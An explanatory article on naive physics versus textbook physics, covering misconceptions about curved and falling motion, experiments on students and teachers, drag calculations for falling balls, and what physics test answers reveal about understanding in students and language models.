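# Naive physics and textbook physics: what a correct answer shows about physical understanding in students and machines

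## What is naive physics, and how does it differ from the physics taught in school?

Naive physics, which psychologists also call intuitive physics or folk physics, is the understanding of the physical world that people have without formal instruction (Vicovaro, 2023, *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*). For example, people expect a box to stop when they stop pushing it, water to run out of a tipped glass, and a brick to fall faster than a sponge. Textbook physics is the body of laws that schools teach, usually applied to simplified situations. The two disagree in places, which matters to anyone who uses a physics test to find out what a student or a machine understands.

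If two balls of the same size, one twice as heavy as the other, are dropped together from the same height, most people with no training in physics expect the heavier one to land first, and they tend to expect a large gap. A student who has just taken a school course says they land together. An engineer asks how high the drop is and whether there is any air, because in air the heavier ball does land first, by a margin that depends on the height. Vicovaro (2014), in *Intuitive physics of free fall*, recounts a measurement by the seventeenth-century astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli, who dropped two such balls of clay from about 85 metres. The heavier one landed 0.83 seconds earlier. From a metre or two, the gap would have been close to nothing. Untrained people are therefore right about which ball lands first but wrong about the size of the gap, while the student's answer is accurate enough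 for a drop from a table but not from a tower.

Researchers use the name "naive physics" for three different things, and a finding about one of them may not hold for the others.

Psychologists often use "naive physics" to mean the beliefs people state when asked. In a 2014 experiment, Vicovaro had 50 psychology students imagine dropping same-sized boxes of 20, 120 and 220 grams from heights of up to 2.25 metres and rate the speed of each box just before it landed. Of the 25 students who did this without holding the box, 20 gave ratings that fitted mass multiplied by height. Only three went by height alone, which is the correct approach for drops this short. On average, the students had studied physics for more than two and a half years. "Untaught" therefore describes where a belief comes from, and the person who holds it may have had many physics lessons.

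Other psychologists use the term for the expectations people show when they watch and handle things, which can be much more accurate than what the same people say or draw. In the experiments of *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, people drew the path of a flying ball badly, but they were accurate on the same paths when they had to catch the ball or release it to hit a target. *Changing predictions, stable recognition* found a similar difference in 130 children aged 5 to 11. The children mostly made wrong predictions about motion down a slope, but when they saw the motion, they largely accepted the correct versions and rejected the incorrect ones. People's actions can also reflect wrong expectations, though. Vicovaro's review describes an experiment in which people walked in a straight line carrying a ball and tried to drop it onto a target on the floor. About half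 let go when the ball was directly above the target and missed, because a ball dropped by a walker keeps moving forward as it falls.

The third meaning comes from artificial intelligence. Smith and Casati (1994), in *Naive Physics*, describe how researchers such as Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Forbus hoped that a written-out theory of the common-sense world would be the foundation for practical success in robotics. Most of such a theory would be too obvious to dispute. Davis (2014), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, gives the example of a watermelon, which does not fit into a sandwich bag and cannot be folded to fit, although a piece cut from it may. While psychologists looked for what people get wrong about the world, the AI researchers wanted to write down the far larger set of things people get right.

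### The physics that schools teach

School mechanics is based on Newton's three laws of motion. Under the first, the law of inertia, an object with no net force on it stays at rest or keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. The physicist Rovelli (2014), in *Aristotle's Physics*, describes steady straight motion as the "natural" motion of Newton's theory, what a body does when nothing acts on it. Only a change of speed or direction needs a cause. Davis discusses an SAT physics practice question that tests this idea. A passenger in a plane with the window shades down lets a ring dangle from a chain, and it points straight at the floor. The plane could be standing still or flying at a constant velocity, and the passenger can't tell which from the ring. If the plane were speeding up, the ring would swing towards the tail.

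Under the second law, force causes acceleration, which is any change in speed or direction, and the acceleration equals the force divided by the mass, a = F/m. The student's answer about the two balls follows from this. Gravity pulls on an object with a force proportional to its mass, F = mg, so dividing by the mass gives a = g, a gain of about 9.8 metres per second every second, whatever the object weighs. Gravity pulls the heavier ball with twice the force, but that ball is also twice as hard to accelerate. The result is exact only in a vacuum. On the Moon, which has almost no air, the Apollo 15 astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather, and they fell with the same acceleration.

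Newton's third law is that when one object pushes on another, the other pushes back just as hard. People who watch a moving object strike a stationary one often overlook that return push, according to Vicovaro's review.

The last two forces on the list are friction and drag. Friction acts between surfaces in contact and resists their sliding over each other. Drag is the resisting force of air or water on a moving object, and it grows with speed. Everyone on Earth grows up with both, which helps to explain why so many people hold the impetus belief, the belief that a moving object carries an inner push that gradually runs out. This contradicts the law of inertia, but Vicovaro notes that it is a reasonable rule of thumb in a world full of friction, where objects slow down and stop when nobody pushes them.

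Textbooks usually leave out friction and drag. Leaving out something real to make a problem solvable is called idealisation. For a falling body, Rovelli writes the full equation, with terms for gravity, buoyancy (the upward push of the surrounding air or water) and drag. Its solution involves a hyperbolic tangent, a function most beginners have never met. Without buoyancy and drag, the speed after t seconds is simply gt.

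Idealising in this way is honest, since every physical theory is right within some range of cases and fails outside it. Rovelli points out that Newton's theory gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong. Physicists still use it because it is accurate for nearly everything else that people deal with. Problems arise when a question describes a real object in a real place, but the expected answer is for the idealised case and the person answering has not been told.

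In an exam, the expected answer is the one on the answer key. The key records what the question's writer had in mind, and it can be wrong even by the textbook's own standards. One question in the same practice exam describes two charged masses in empty space that stay the same distance apart indefinitely, so their electric repulsion must exactly balance their gravitational attraction. The intended answer is that both charges are positive, but Davis points out that they could equally well both be negative.

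Physics concept inventories are multiple-choice tests designed to detect naive physics. They need little or no calculation, and their wrong options are common misconceptions. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), which appeared in 1992 and has 30 questions on force and motion. A student who can put numbers into a = F/m may still believe in impetus. An ordinary exam doesn't reveal this belief because the student can answer by calculating, but a concept inventory includes it as one of the options.

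### Where intuition and the textbook part, and where they need each other

Some intuitions about motion are wrong even under real-world conditions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, a 1980 newspaper report, described an experiment with 47 students, of whom 15 had no formal physics education, 22 had taken one high school course and 10 had taken at least one college course. The students looked at diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and drew the path each ball would take once the forces that curved its motion were gone. The correct answer is always a straight line. For a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 33 percent drew a path that kept curving. Air and friction would slow a real ball slightly, but they would not keep it curving.

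In other cases intuition is right about the world and the answer key is wrong. The 2014 New York State science test for fourth-graders gave the noon temperature in a city on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and asked pupils to predict the fifth from the pattern. The intended answer was 54. Anyone who has lived through a March knows that the weather is not this regular, and a child who wrote that nobody could say would have been correct but lost the mark. Davis found it appalling that the exam included the question. It is fair to reply that the mention of a pattern makes this a question about number sequences, but then it does not belong on a science test. One bad question is not evidence that such questions are common.

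Sometimes the two do not compete, because intuition supplies something the textbook never states. To answer the question about the ring on the plane, a student needs the law of inertia, but also has to know that the floor of a plane is parallel to its wings and what happens to a ring on a chain when you hold the other end. Davis judged that none of the other 74 questions on that practice exam drew on everyday knowledge nearly as richly. Chemistry also relies on unstated knowledge. A student following an experiment has to know that liquid can be poured from a test tube into a beaker, and that it will spill if the test tube is held upside down over the table. Chemistry textbooks don't explain this because their readers already know it.

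### From a correct answer to understanding

A teacher who marks an answer correct normally wants to conclude that the student understands the physics. That conclusion can be wrong, because a student may have memorised that balls leave curved tubes in a straight line and still expect a real ball to keep curving. A correct answer from someone who lacks the understanding the test is meant to measure is a false positive. The question about March temperatures can produce the opposite error, because a child who thought about the weather loses the mark.

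Exams concentrate on what people find difficult and skip what everybody knows, because a question that every candidate gets right doesn't help distinguish between them. Leaving out everyday knowledge does little harm when exams are used to judge students' understanding. Davis argues that a person's mastery of the difficult part of a subject is a fairly reliable sign that they have mastered the whole, but this need not be true of a machine. Davis asks the reader to imagine a program that can manipulate the equations of general relativity but has no knowledge of how things work in the ordinary world.

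The machines now tested on physics exams are mostly language models. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its developers then train it further to give useful answers, and it writes its replies one piece at a time. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (Bralin and Rebello, 2025) tests one of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, on problems from a standard undergraduate textbook.

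A model that has learned only from text has never dropped or caught anything. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes models' mistakes about everyday objects to this lack of physical grounding and calls the failures fundamental. Some of the formal physics failures it lists come from o1 and o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025 that later ones have long since surpassed, so the survey is a poor guide to how often current models go wrong. Its argument about where a model's physical knowledge comes from does not depend on those error rates, but "fundamental" is a strong word for failures observed in particular models at a particular time.

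Textbook problems usually come already idealised, with a frictionless slope or a massless string. Bralin and Rebello describe an earlier test in which ChatGPT received 40 real-world problems and had to decide what to assume and what to neglect. It failed to make reasonable assumptions or to estimate the quantities it needed, a weakness that success on textbook problems would not have revealed.

A test does not necessarily measure everyday physical sense just because its makers call it a test of common sense. *NewtPhys* (2026) compared how vision-language models, which process images or video as well as text, scored on its own physics questions and on eight existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems. Overall, the two sets of scores correlated fairly well, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.72 for questions about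 spatial relations and camera viewpoint, but only 0.36 for mechanics and 0.39 for the properties of materials.

Suppose someone asks a language model which of the two balls lands first, and it answers that they land together. That answer would be marked correct whether the model applied a = F/m and assumed a vacuum or repeated the sentence that follows the question in many textbooks. If it repeated the sentence, it might give the same answer when the question mentions a tower, a strong wind and a ball made of paper.

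## Which everyday expectations about motion are wrong, and how firmly do people hold them?

People's answers about motion also depend on how a question is asked, often on details that don't affect the physics. Psychologists discovered this while trying to explain a few errors that a large share of adults make.

The best-known error is expecting a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green of Johns Hopkins University published an experiment on this with 47 students in 1980. Inside the tube, the wall pushes the ball sideways and bends its path. At the mouth of the tube the push ends, so the ball goes straight on in the direction it was moving at that moment. A third of the students drew a curved path for the C-shaped tube and 51 percent did for a spiral one, the Christian Science Monitor reported, and 30 percent made the same mistake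 about a ball whirled on a string. In interviews, some of them explained that the tube or the string had given the ball a curving "momentum" that would eventually run out.

Hubbard (2022) notes in *The possibility of an impetus heuristic* that students without a high school physics course made the most errors and those with a college course the fewest. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, Jennings and Davies (2017) put the average share of curved-path responses across five earlier studies at about 36 percent. Among people with no formal physics education it was 49 percent, so about half of them did not make this error.

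A ball dropped from a moving plane starts with the plane's forward speed, and drag reduces that speed only gradually, so the ball travels forward in an arc as it falls. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, cite a McCloskey study in which 36 percent of people expected the ball to fall straight down. In another of McCloskey's pencil-and-paper tasks, about half did. The belief starts early. Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985), in *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, found that preschool and kindergarten children generally expected a ball to fall straight down whether it rolled off a table or fell from a moving model train.

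This error may come partly from what people see. Vicovaro reports that about half of the participants who watched videos and animations of such a release said the ball fell vertically. If the ball keeps pace with its carrier, an observer who follows the carrier sees the ball fall straight down from it. That describes the ball's motion correctly relative to the carrier but not relative to the ground.

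The physicist John Clement reported in 1982 that introductory physics students often believed that a moving object has a force on it in the direction of motion, stronger than any force opposing it. They thought the object slows because this force is "dying out" and speeds up because it is "building up". After a coin tossed straight up leaves the hand, the only forces on it as it rises are gravity and drag, both downward. A student with the belief Clement described adds an upward force left over from the hand, which fades until gravity is stronger. The student will still correctly predict that the coin rises, slows, stops and falls, so the mistake shows only when the student is asked about the forces.

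People also misjudge speed. They tend to think that a thrown ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the hand and is fastest about a third of the way along its path, but it starts to slow immediately. On a ramp with negligible friction, a marble's speed depends only on its vertical distance h below its starting point (v ∝ √h), so a marble four times as far down moves twice as fast, however steep the track is at that spot. In studies by the psychologist Doug Rohrer, people instead expected the marble to move faster wherever the track was steeper. When they watched animations, most found that incorrect motion more natural than the correct one.

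### The same physics, asked differently

Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, laid a clear plastic spiral tube on a table and asked 80 students to draw the path of a ball bearing rolling out of it. They also asked them to imagine a hose attached to the same tube and to draw the path of the water. The physics is the same in both cases, but only 31 students drew the correct, straight path for the ball, compared with 53 for the water.

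Answering the water problem correctly did not reliably help people solve the ball problem. Among the 53 students who got the water problem right, 15 of the 26 who had done it first solved the ball problem, compared with 10 of the 27 who had done the ball problem first. That difference could be chance, though the groups were too small to rule out a real benefit. In a second experiment, Kaiser and colleagues gave 81 women a ball problem and two familiar problems, one about water and one about a rifle with a curved barrel. Among those who solved both familiar problems, 11 of the 21 who did them first solved the ball problem, as did 17 of the 30 who did them last, so there was no sign of a benefit.

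When asked why, students who got the familiar problems right but the ball problem wrong pointed to irrelevant differences. They said that the bullet was faster, that the barrel had fewer turns, or that water could not pick up a curve the way a solid ball could. One student, who had got As in two years of high school physics, said that bullets always go straight and that water comes straight out of a hose however twisted it is, but pictured the ball "following around the tube".

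People sometimes judge motion more accurately when they see it animated. Hubbard cites a 1985 study in which people who saw an animated ball leave a curved tube were less likely to prefer the incorrect curved path than people who saw a still drawing. But McCloskey and a colleague found no significant difference between moving and still displays, and neither did Cooke and Breedin, who gave 60 people 12 problems about a ball in a coiled tube, a ball rolling off a cliff, a ball cut loose from a pendulum and a rocket firing its engine.

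In their experiment, the 30 people who had taken a college physics course with a laboratory did equally well whether they drew the path or chose it from four pictures. The other 30 got 41 percent right when drawing and 61 percent right when choosing, and the gap varied widely from problem to problem.

| Problem | Correct when drawing (of 45 answers) | Correct when choosing (of 45 answers) |
|---|---|---|
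| Ball leaving a coiled tube | 39 | 39 |
| Ball rolling off a cliff | 18 | 31 |
| Ball cut loose from a pendulum | 11 | 30 |
| Rocket firing its engine | 5 | 10 |

Cooke and Breedin's tube results are much better than those of Kaiser and colleagues, which may be partly due to the scoring. Kaiser and colleagues accepted a path only if it bent by no more than 10 degrees, whereas Cooke and Breedin's judges matched each drawing to whichever of the four printed paths it most resembled. The percentage of people who "believe" in curved paths is therefore hard to interpret unless the method used to measure it is also reported.

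People were confident in their answers. On a scale from 1 ("not confident") to 4 ("very confident"), those without a college course averaged 3.3, and they were just as confident when drawing an answer as when choosing one, although they did much worse when drawing. *Cognitive science and science education* (Carey, 1986) describes misconceptions of this kind as very resistant to teaching. Yet people are confident in answers that would have been different if the question had been worded differently or had offered pictures to choose from.

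People can also give better answers when asked to imagine performing an action. Vicovaro describes an experiment in which people predicted the surface of the liquid in a tilted glass more accurately when they imagined tilting the glass themselves. In another, people reasoned incorrectly about friction in the abstract but made correct predictions when they imagined pushing the object.

### Four explanations

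McCloskey (1983), in *Naive Theories of Motion*, argued that the impetus belief amounts to a well-developed theory of motion that people acquire through experience and that resembles one scholars held before Newton. By his count, 11 of the 13 people he interviewed held this theory. It explains why people expect a ball to keep curving after it leaves a curved tube, if impetus can be curved, and why they think a fading upward force acts on a tossed coin.

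But a general theory should give the same answer to problems that differ only in ways the theory ignores. Impetus theory gives no reason to expect a solid ball, but not water, to pick up a curve. Cooke and Breedin counted impetus ideas in only 83 of their 720 written explanations, even with a very broad definition of impetus, and concluded that people make up their answers on the spot from whatever the problem suggests. Their count is probably low, because nearly half of the explanations were too vague to reveal any belief, and longer interviews might have brought out more impetus ideas. Impetus theory also doesn't explain the belief that a thrown ball speeds up after release, since a ball that is losing impetus should never speed up. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), who studied this belief, suggest that observers project their own intentions onto the ball.

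Andrea diSessa, a researcher in physics education, proposed that intuitive physics consists of many small, weakly connected pieces of knowledge, each of which applies to a few kinds of situation. He called them phenomenological primitives, meaning simple ideas drawn directly from experience. One that he found in interviews with physics students is "all motion dies away." On this account, people give different answers for the water and the ball because the two problems bring different pieces to mind. The proposal also fits another result in Vicovaro's review. People have a correct sense of how a lever balances, which most have experienced on a seesaw, but a poor sense of how hydraulic pressures balance, although the two laws have the same form. The proposal's weakness is that it gives little basis for predicting which piece a new problem will bring to mind, so it can accommodate almost any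 pattern of answers. It also doesn't explain by itself why so many people draw the same wrong curve.

A more optimistic view has been influential since 2013, when Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people predict events by running a simulation in their heads. In their account, someone judging whether a stack of blocks will fall first forms a rough three-dimensional model of where each block is, with some uncertainty because vision is imprecise. The person then runs the model forward under roughly Newtonian rules, much as the physics software in a video game would, and repeats this with slightly different positions. If the tower falls in 80 of 100 runs, the person judges that it will probably fall. A barely stable tower will fall in many of the runs, so the person can misjudge it without holding any false belief about physics.

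This account does well on towers, colliding balls and pouring liquids. It also does well on the pendulum. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, had students watch a ball swinging on a screen, and either move a bucket to catch the ball after the cord was cut or choose the moment to cut the cord. The physics of the flight is standard:

x = x₀ + vₓt

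y = y₀ + vᵧt − ½gt²

Here x₀ and y₀ are the ball's position at release, vₓ and vᵧ are its sideways and upward speeds, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The students' choices fitted these equations once Smith and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about the pendulum's distance and for errors that build up as a person extrapolates the path. Each student did 480 of these trials before drawing the path badly on paper. The screen hid the ball's flight, so the students learned only whether they had hit or missed.

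The old errors also occur in dynamic or realistic scenes, although supporters of simulation conclude that they belong mostly to still diagrams and verbal questions. A recent entry on intuitive physics in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science goes too far in describing the errors as largely absent from such scenes. Some people walking with a ball drop it too late, and Rohrer's participants preferred the wrong motion while watching it. In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues themselves had students watch the pendulum move before drawing, and found no evidence that the students then used more accurate physics.

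Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues tested the simulation account more directly. If people simulate a collapsing tower, they should notice when the blocks in the pile differ in number or shape from those in the tower, but participants were poor at this. If people simulate two balls rolling down a course of ramps and obstacles, they should be able to say which will land first, but participants did worse than chance and tended to reverse the order. Participants also judged a ball more likely to be hit by another ball and touch the grass than to touch the grass at all. This is impossible, because the ball touches the grass in every case where both things happen.

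Ilona Bass and colleagues replied in 2021 that people simulate only part of a scene. Video games save computing power by leaving objects "asleep" until they matter, and people may do the same. This could explain the impossible judgement about the grass. Someone asked only about the grass may leave the second ball asleep, so their simulation omits the collision that would have knocked the first ball down. The reply is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because nobody has said which objects people will leave asleep. Vicovaro adds that people also make large errors about objects they are plainly paying attention to, such as a thrown ball.

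The remaining explanation is that people take rules of thumb that work in one setting and extend them to others. Hubbard treats impetus as such a rule. People expect an object that has been guided to keep moving for a while as if it were still being guided. The rule is false, but it takes little effort and often gives nearly the right answer. Hubbard estimates that between 30 and 50 percent of participants in experiments like the one with the tube give answers that fit it. Vicovaro traces many of the rules to handling things. A kicked ball goes where the foot sent it, faster after a harder kick and slower if it is heavy, and then stops. A person who takes force as a guide to speed will expect a marble to be fastest where the slope is steepest, and heavy things to fall faster than light ones.

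The best evidence for a rule of thumb comes from an experiment that Jennings and Davies describe, in which physicists and non-physicists drew the path of a ball leaving a spiral. When they had to answer as fast as they could, both groups fell back on curved paths. Research on children also fits. *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986) found that preschoolers and kindergartners did as well on the curved tube as college students, while school-age children did worse. School-age children may have learned that things tend to keep going the way they are going, and applied this to curves. Experience can even make people worse at a task. Waitresses made more errors than other groups about the surface of the liquid in a tilted glass, perhaps because their work trains them to attend to the glass.

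The curved-path rule may also come from watching people, who curve as they walk out of a spiral maze. Dye, in a study from Arizona State University, explores the idea that people expect the ball to move the same way.

The rule-of-thumb account has the same weakness as diSessa's. When a finding does not fit a rule, Hubbard suggests that it may mark the rule's boundary rather than count against it, but unless someone states the boundaries beforehand, no result can refute the rule. Still, the account explains drawn and spoken answers better than simulation does, and it does not require people to be as consistent as McCloskey's theory does. Simulation better explains how people judge towers and aim at buckets, so recent work tends to combine the two. Felix Sosa, Samuel Gershman and Tomer Ullman (2025) are among those who propose that people switch between simulation and shortcuts that take less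 computation, depending on the situation. One such shortcut might be to assume that tall towers of blocks fall. According to the Encyclopedia's entry, there is no strong consensus on which framework is correct.

### Failing on paper and succeeding in action

If people predict motion in more than one way, a test can show only the way they use in that test. Jennings and Davies gave 24 students the spiral problem on paper, asked 23 others to choose among paths drawn beside a real spiral tube, and had another 22 try to catch a metal ball as it rolled out of the real tube. The catchers were much more accurate than either of the other groups. The students who chose a path beside the real tube did no better than those who worked on paper, so seeing the tube did not help by itself.

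The drawings suggest that many of these students misunderstand motion, although they can catch a ball as if they understood it. Catching is weaker evidence, because a person may be able to catch a ball without knowing where it is going. Baseball outfielders can reach a fly ball without predicting where it will land, by running so that it appears to move in a straight line at a constant speed. In virtual reality, they can catch balls whose paths break the laws of physics. People's actions can also be mistaken. When McCloskey and a colleague asked people to push a puck through a curved channel, 25 percent moved it as though it would curve by itself, although a straight push would have worked.

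A correct answer on paper can also mislead. Cooke and Breedin asked people to explain every path they drew or chose, and marked the explanation wrong for 55 percent of the correct paths. Many of those explanations were only incomplete, so the figure overstates how many people had misunderstood. On average, 68 percent of a person's correct choices came with a faulty explanation, compared with 49 percent of correct drawings. Choosing from four pictures raised the scores of people who had not taken a college physics course, but a correct choice showed less reliably than a correct drawing that the person knew why the ball went that way.

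## Do heavier things really fall faster?

In Vicovaro's 2014 experiment, 43 of the 50 psychology students said that an object's falling speed increases with its mass. Psychologists call this the mass-speed belief. It is often true, unlike the belief that a ball keeps curving after it leaves a tube. If two balls of the same size fall through air, the heavier one lands first. The gap can be several seconds or less than a thousandth of a second, and both untrained people and physics teachers often misjudge how large it will be.

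### How a ball falls through air

Gravity pulls a dropped ball down with a force mg, where m is its mass and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Drag pushes up on it with a force kv², where v is its speed and

k = ½ρC_dA

Here ρ is the density of the air, A is the area of the ball's cross-section, and C_d is the drag coefficient, a number that depends mainly on shape and is about 0.47 for a sphere. So k depends on the size of the ball but not on its weight. Newton's second law gives

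m dv/dt = mg − kv²

At the moment of release there is no drag, and every ball accelerates at g. Drag grows as the ball speeds up. In a long enough fall it comes to equal the ball's weight, and the ball then falls at a steady terminal speed:

v_T = √(mg/k)

Dividing the equation of motion by m and substituting v_T turns it into dv/dt = g(1 − v²/v_T²). Separating the variables and integrating from rest gives the speed after t seconds:

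v = v_T tanh(gt/v_T)

Integrating again gives the distance fallen:

y = (v_T²/g) ln cosh(gt/v_T)

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, climbs almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. Early in a fall, these equations therefore give nearly the same numbers as the textbook's v = gt and y = ½gt². Much later, the speed is simply v_T. The time to fall from a height h is

t = (v_T/g) arcosh(e^(gh/v_T²))

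The solution printed in Rovelli's paper lacks a factor of 1/m inside the tanh. Without it, a heavier ball appears to settle to its terminal speed sooner than a lighter one of the same size, when in fact it takes longer.

Weight affects the fall only through the terminal speed, v_T. If two balls are the same size and one is ten times as heavy, its terminal speed is about 3.2 times as high (the square root of ten), so the air slows it less. Two balls with the same terminal speed fall together whatever they weigh. Spheres have the same terminal speed when their ratio of cross-section to mass, A/m, is the same.

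### The 5-pound ball and the 50-pound ball

In a 1983 study of students' ideas about motion, R. J. Whitaker asked students to imagine dropping two balls of the same diameter, one weighing 5 pounds and the other 50, from the roof of a building, and to say whether the heavier one would land sooner, later or at the same time. Whitaker marked "at the same time" as correct. But the question doesn't tell students to ignore air resistance, and Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues (2023), who quote it in *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience*, point out that the correct answer is "sooner".

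The question doesn't give the height of the roof or the size of the balls, so suppose that the roof is 30 metres up, the balls are 20 centimetres across and the air has its usual density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. The lighter ball has a terminal speed of about 50 metres per second and the heavier one about 158. The lighter ball lands after 2.52 seconds and the heavier one after 2.48. In a vacuum, both would take 2.47 seconds. These times leave out buoyancy, which would add two or three thousandths of a second to the gap.

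The same calculation for other heights shows how quickly the gap shrinks:

| Height of drop | Gap between landings | Lighter ball's height when the heavier one lands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.0007 s | 5 mm |
| 10 m | 0.008 s | 11 cm |
| 30 m | 0.044 s | 1 m |
| 50 m | 0.09 s | 2.7 m |

In a short drop, air resistance leaves a ball roughly kh²/3m behind where it would be in a vacuum, so doubling the height makes the shortfall about four times as large. Nobody could see a gap of 5 millimetres between two balls hitting the floor at 6 metres per second. If the balls are dropped from 30 metres, an observer looking at the right spot might notice the lighter one still in the air when the heavier one lands.

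Ignoring the air, as Whitaker's key does, is a reasonable way to estimate how long the balls take to fall, but not to decide which lands first. Ferreira, Seyffert and Lemmer (2017), in *Developing a graphical tool for students to understand air resistance*, propose that a calculation may ignore the air as long as the ball falls at least 95 percent of the distance it would have fallen in a vacuum. By their figures, the limit is a little over 1 metre for a ping-pong ball, 9 or 10 metres for a tennis ball and more than 300 metres for a shot. By the same standard, Whitaker's lighter ball is effectively in free fall up to about 42 metres, and leaving out the air would make the calculated fall time wrong by about 2 percent at most. But the air causes the whole difference between the two balls' landing times, so a calculation that ignores it cannot show which lands first.

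The first question of the Force Concept Inventory avoids this problem. In the version used in a questionnaire by the UMass Physics Education Research Group (2002), two metal balls of the same size, one twice as heavy as the other, fall from the top of a two-storey building. The correct option is that the time will be "about the same" for both. The alternatives are that one ball takes about half as long as the other or "considerably less" time. If the balls are 10 centimetres across and weigh 2 and 4 kilograms, and the building is 6 metres high, the lighter one is about 7 millimetres behind when the heavier one lands. A student who knows that the heavier ball lands slightly earlier can still choose the correct option, because the question tests whether students know that the difference is small. The word "about" is essential but easy to drop, and *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of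 Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) summarises the same option as "same".

### Seeing the difference

Between 1640 and 1650, Riccioli and his fellow Jesuits dropped pairs of balls from the Asinelli tower in Bologna. Graney (2012) translated the account in *Beyond Galileo*. Three or four of the witnesses were masters of philosophy or theology who believed that any two heavy bodies released together land together. They gave up this opinion when they saw that a hollow 10-ounce clay ball was still at least 15 feet above the pavement when a solid 20-ounce ball of the same size hit the ground. The group repeated that drop twelve times with similar results.

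The 0.83-second gap that Vicovaro quotes from this experiment is almost certainly wrong. Riccioli timed the balls with a pendulum that made six strokes a second, and counted 23 strokes for the heavier ball and 26 for the lighter. The difference of three strokes is half a second, but Riccioli's conversion into seconds gives 0.83. Graney found that simulations easily reproduce the 15 feet but cannot reproduce even the half second. A ball dropped from that tower reaches about 30 metres per second, so it covers the last 15 feet in roughly 0.15 seconds. Riccioli found it easier to judge the remaining distance than the time, and filled the table of results with distances, which are more reliable than the times.

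*Epistemic Emotions and Observations Are Intertwined in Scientific Sensemaking* describes a classroom exercise in which upper secondary students watched two stacks of paper muffin cups fall, one always twice as heavy as the other. With 2 cups against 4, the heavier stack clearly lands first. With 16 against 32, the stacks seem to land together, and the gap is visible only in slow motion. The ratio of the weights and the area each stack presents to the air are the same in both cases, but the larger stacks are heavy enough for drag to matter little. So a student cannot work out the size of the gap from the ratio of the weights alone.

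Ordinary objects dropped from a window show the same thing. In Diagonal Argument's *Aristotle and Falling Objects*, a blog post by a former high school physics teacher, students timed falls of about 7 metres with stopwatches. A 6.2-kilogram bowling ball averaged 1.17 seconds and a 45-gram golf ball averaged 1.15, a difference well within the error of timing by hand, although the bowling ball is 138 times as heavy. A 5-gram imitation golf ball took 1.64 seconds, so anyone watching would have seen it land later.

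### What physics lessons do to the belief

Potvin and colleagues studied how ideas about falling change with schooling. From November 2020 to April 2021, they gave an online task to 953 people in Québec, from young children to university physics teachers. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a person about to release two objects from the roof of a 100-storey building, either on Earth or on the airless Moon. The objects were feathers, small and large balls of metal and wood, ordinary tennis balls, and tennis balls filled with metal. Participants knew how the objects ranked by weight. They pressed a key to say which object would land first or that both would land together, answering as fast as they could while still giving their best answer.

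Each person's score for a belief was the share of their answers that fitted it. Scores for the mass-speed belief decreased with training (a correlation of −0.32), while scores for the simultaneous-fall belief, that all objects land together whether or not there is air, increased (0.37). Secondary and college teachers held the simultaneous-fall belief most strongly.

These two correlations alone do not show that training does harm, because "together" is the correct answer on the Moon, and part of the change comes from people learning this. Accuracy on the Moon trials rose with training. Every group with university training in mechanics scored above 85 percent, and the college mechanics teachers were almost perfect. On the Earth trials, accuracy fell with training (a correlation of −0.27), and secondary and college teachers scored close to 33 percent, the score that guessing would produce.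 The people with the least training and those with the most, the university teachers, did best on the Earth trials.

The difference in fall times was also large enough to matter. From a roof 300 metres up, an ordinary tennis ball takes about 14 seconds to reach the ground, and one weighted to match a solid steel ball of the same size takes about 8. The teachers applied the rule they had learned for a vacuum to a fall in which air makes a difference of about 6 seconds.

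Reaction times suggest that the rule that objects fall simultaneously influenced even people who knew better. They took longer to answer correctly when the correct answer contradicted the rule than when it agreed with it. The delay was more than 0.3 seconds among people who had taken a first physics course and more than half a second among university teachers. This fits wider evidence that old beliefs survive training, except that here the interfering belief comes from physics lessons.

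Only nine of the study's participants were university teachers, so their recovery on the Earth trials may not be typical. The researchers recruited some people through schools and others through social media, so the groups may have differed in ways other than training. They tested each person once, comparing different people instead of following the same people through school. The task rewarded speed, and with paper and a few minutes some teachers might have remembered air resistance, though the researchers point out that the university teachers were just as rushed. They also suggest that secondary and college teachers pass the simultaneous-fall belief on to their students, which is plausible, but they did not observe any teaching.

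Other researchers have found the same pattern. *The Galileo bias* (Oberle, McBeath and colleagues, 2005) is named for the belief that all objects fall at the same rate, even in air. Their survey found that many people hold this belief and that it is strongest among those with formal physics instruction. Lehavi and Galili (2009), in *The status of Galileo's law of free-fall*, found that physics students and high school teachers were unaware of the conditions under which the law holds. They also point out, as textbooks usually don't, that the ball pulls the Earth towards it, so for an observer on the ground the acceleration depends slightly on the ball's mass even without air. For a 50-pound ball, the correction is a few parts in a trillion trillion.

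According to Vicovaro, Oberle and colleagues also had people stand at the top of a building and try to release two balls, which differed in size, mass or density, so that they would hit the ground at the same moment. When the balls differed in mass, people tended to let go of both at once, and the balls landed almost together. Vicovaro takes this as evidence that the belief that heavier things fall faster does not affect people's actions. A 1989 study in which people caught a ball dropped from above their hand fits with this, since the timing of their muscles depended on the height of the drop but not on the ball's mass.

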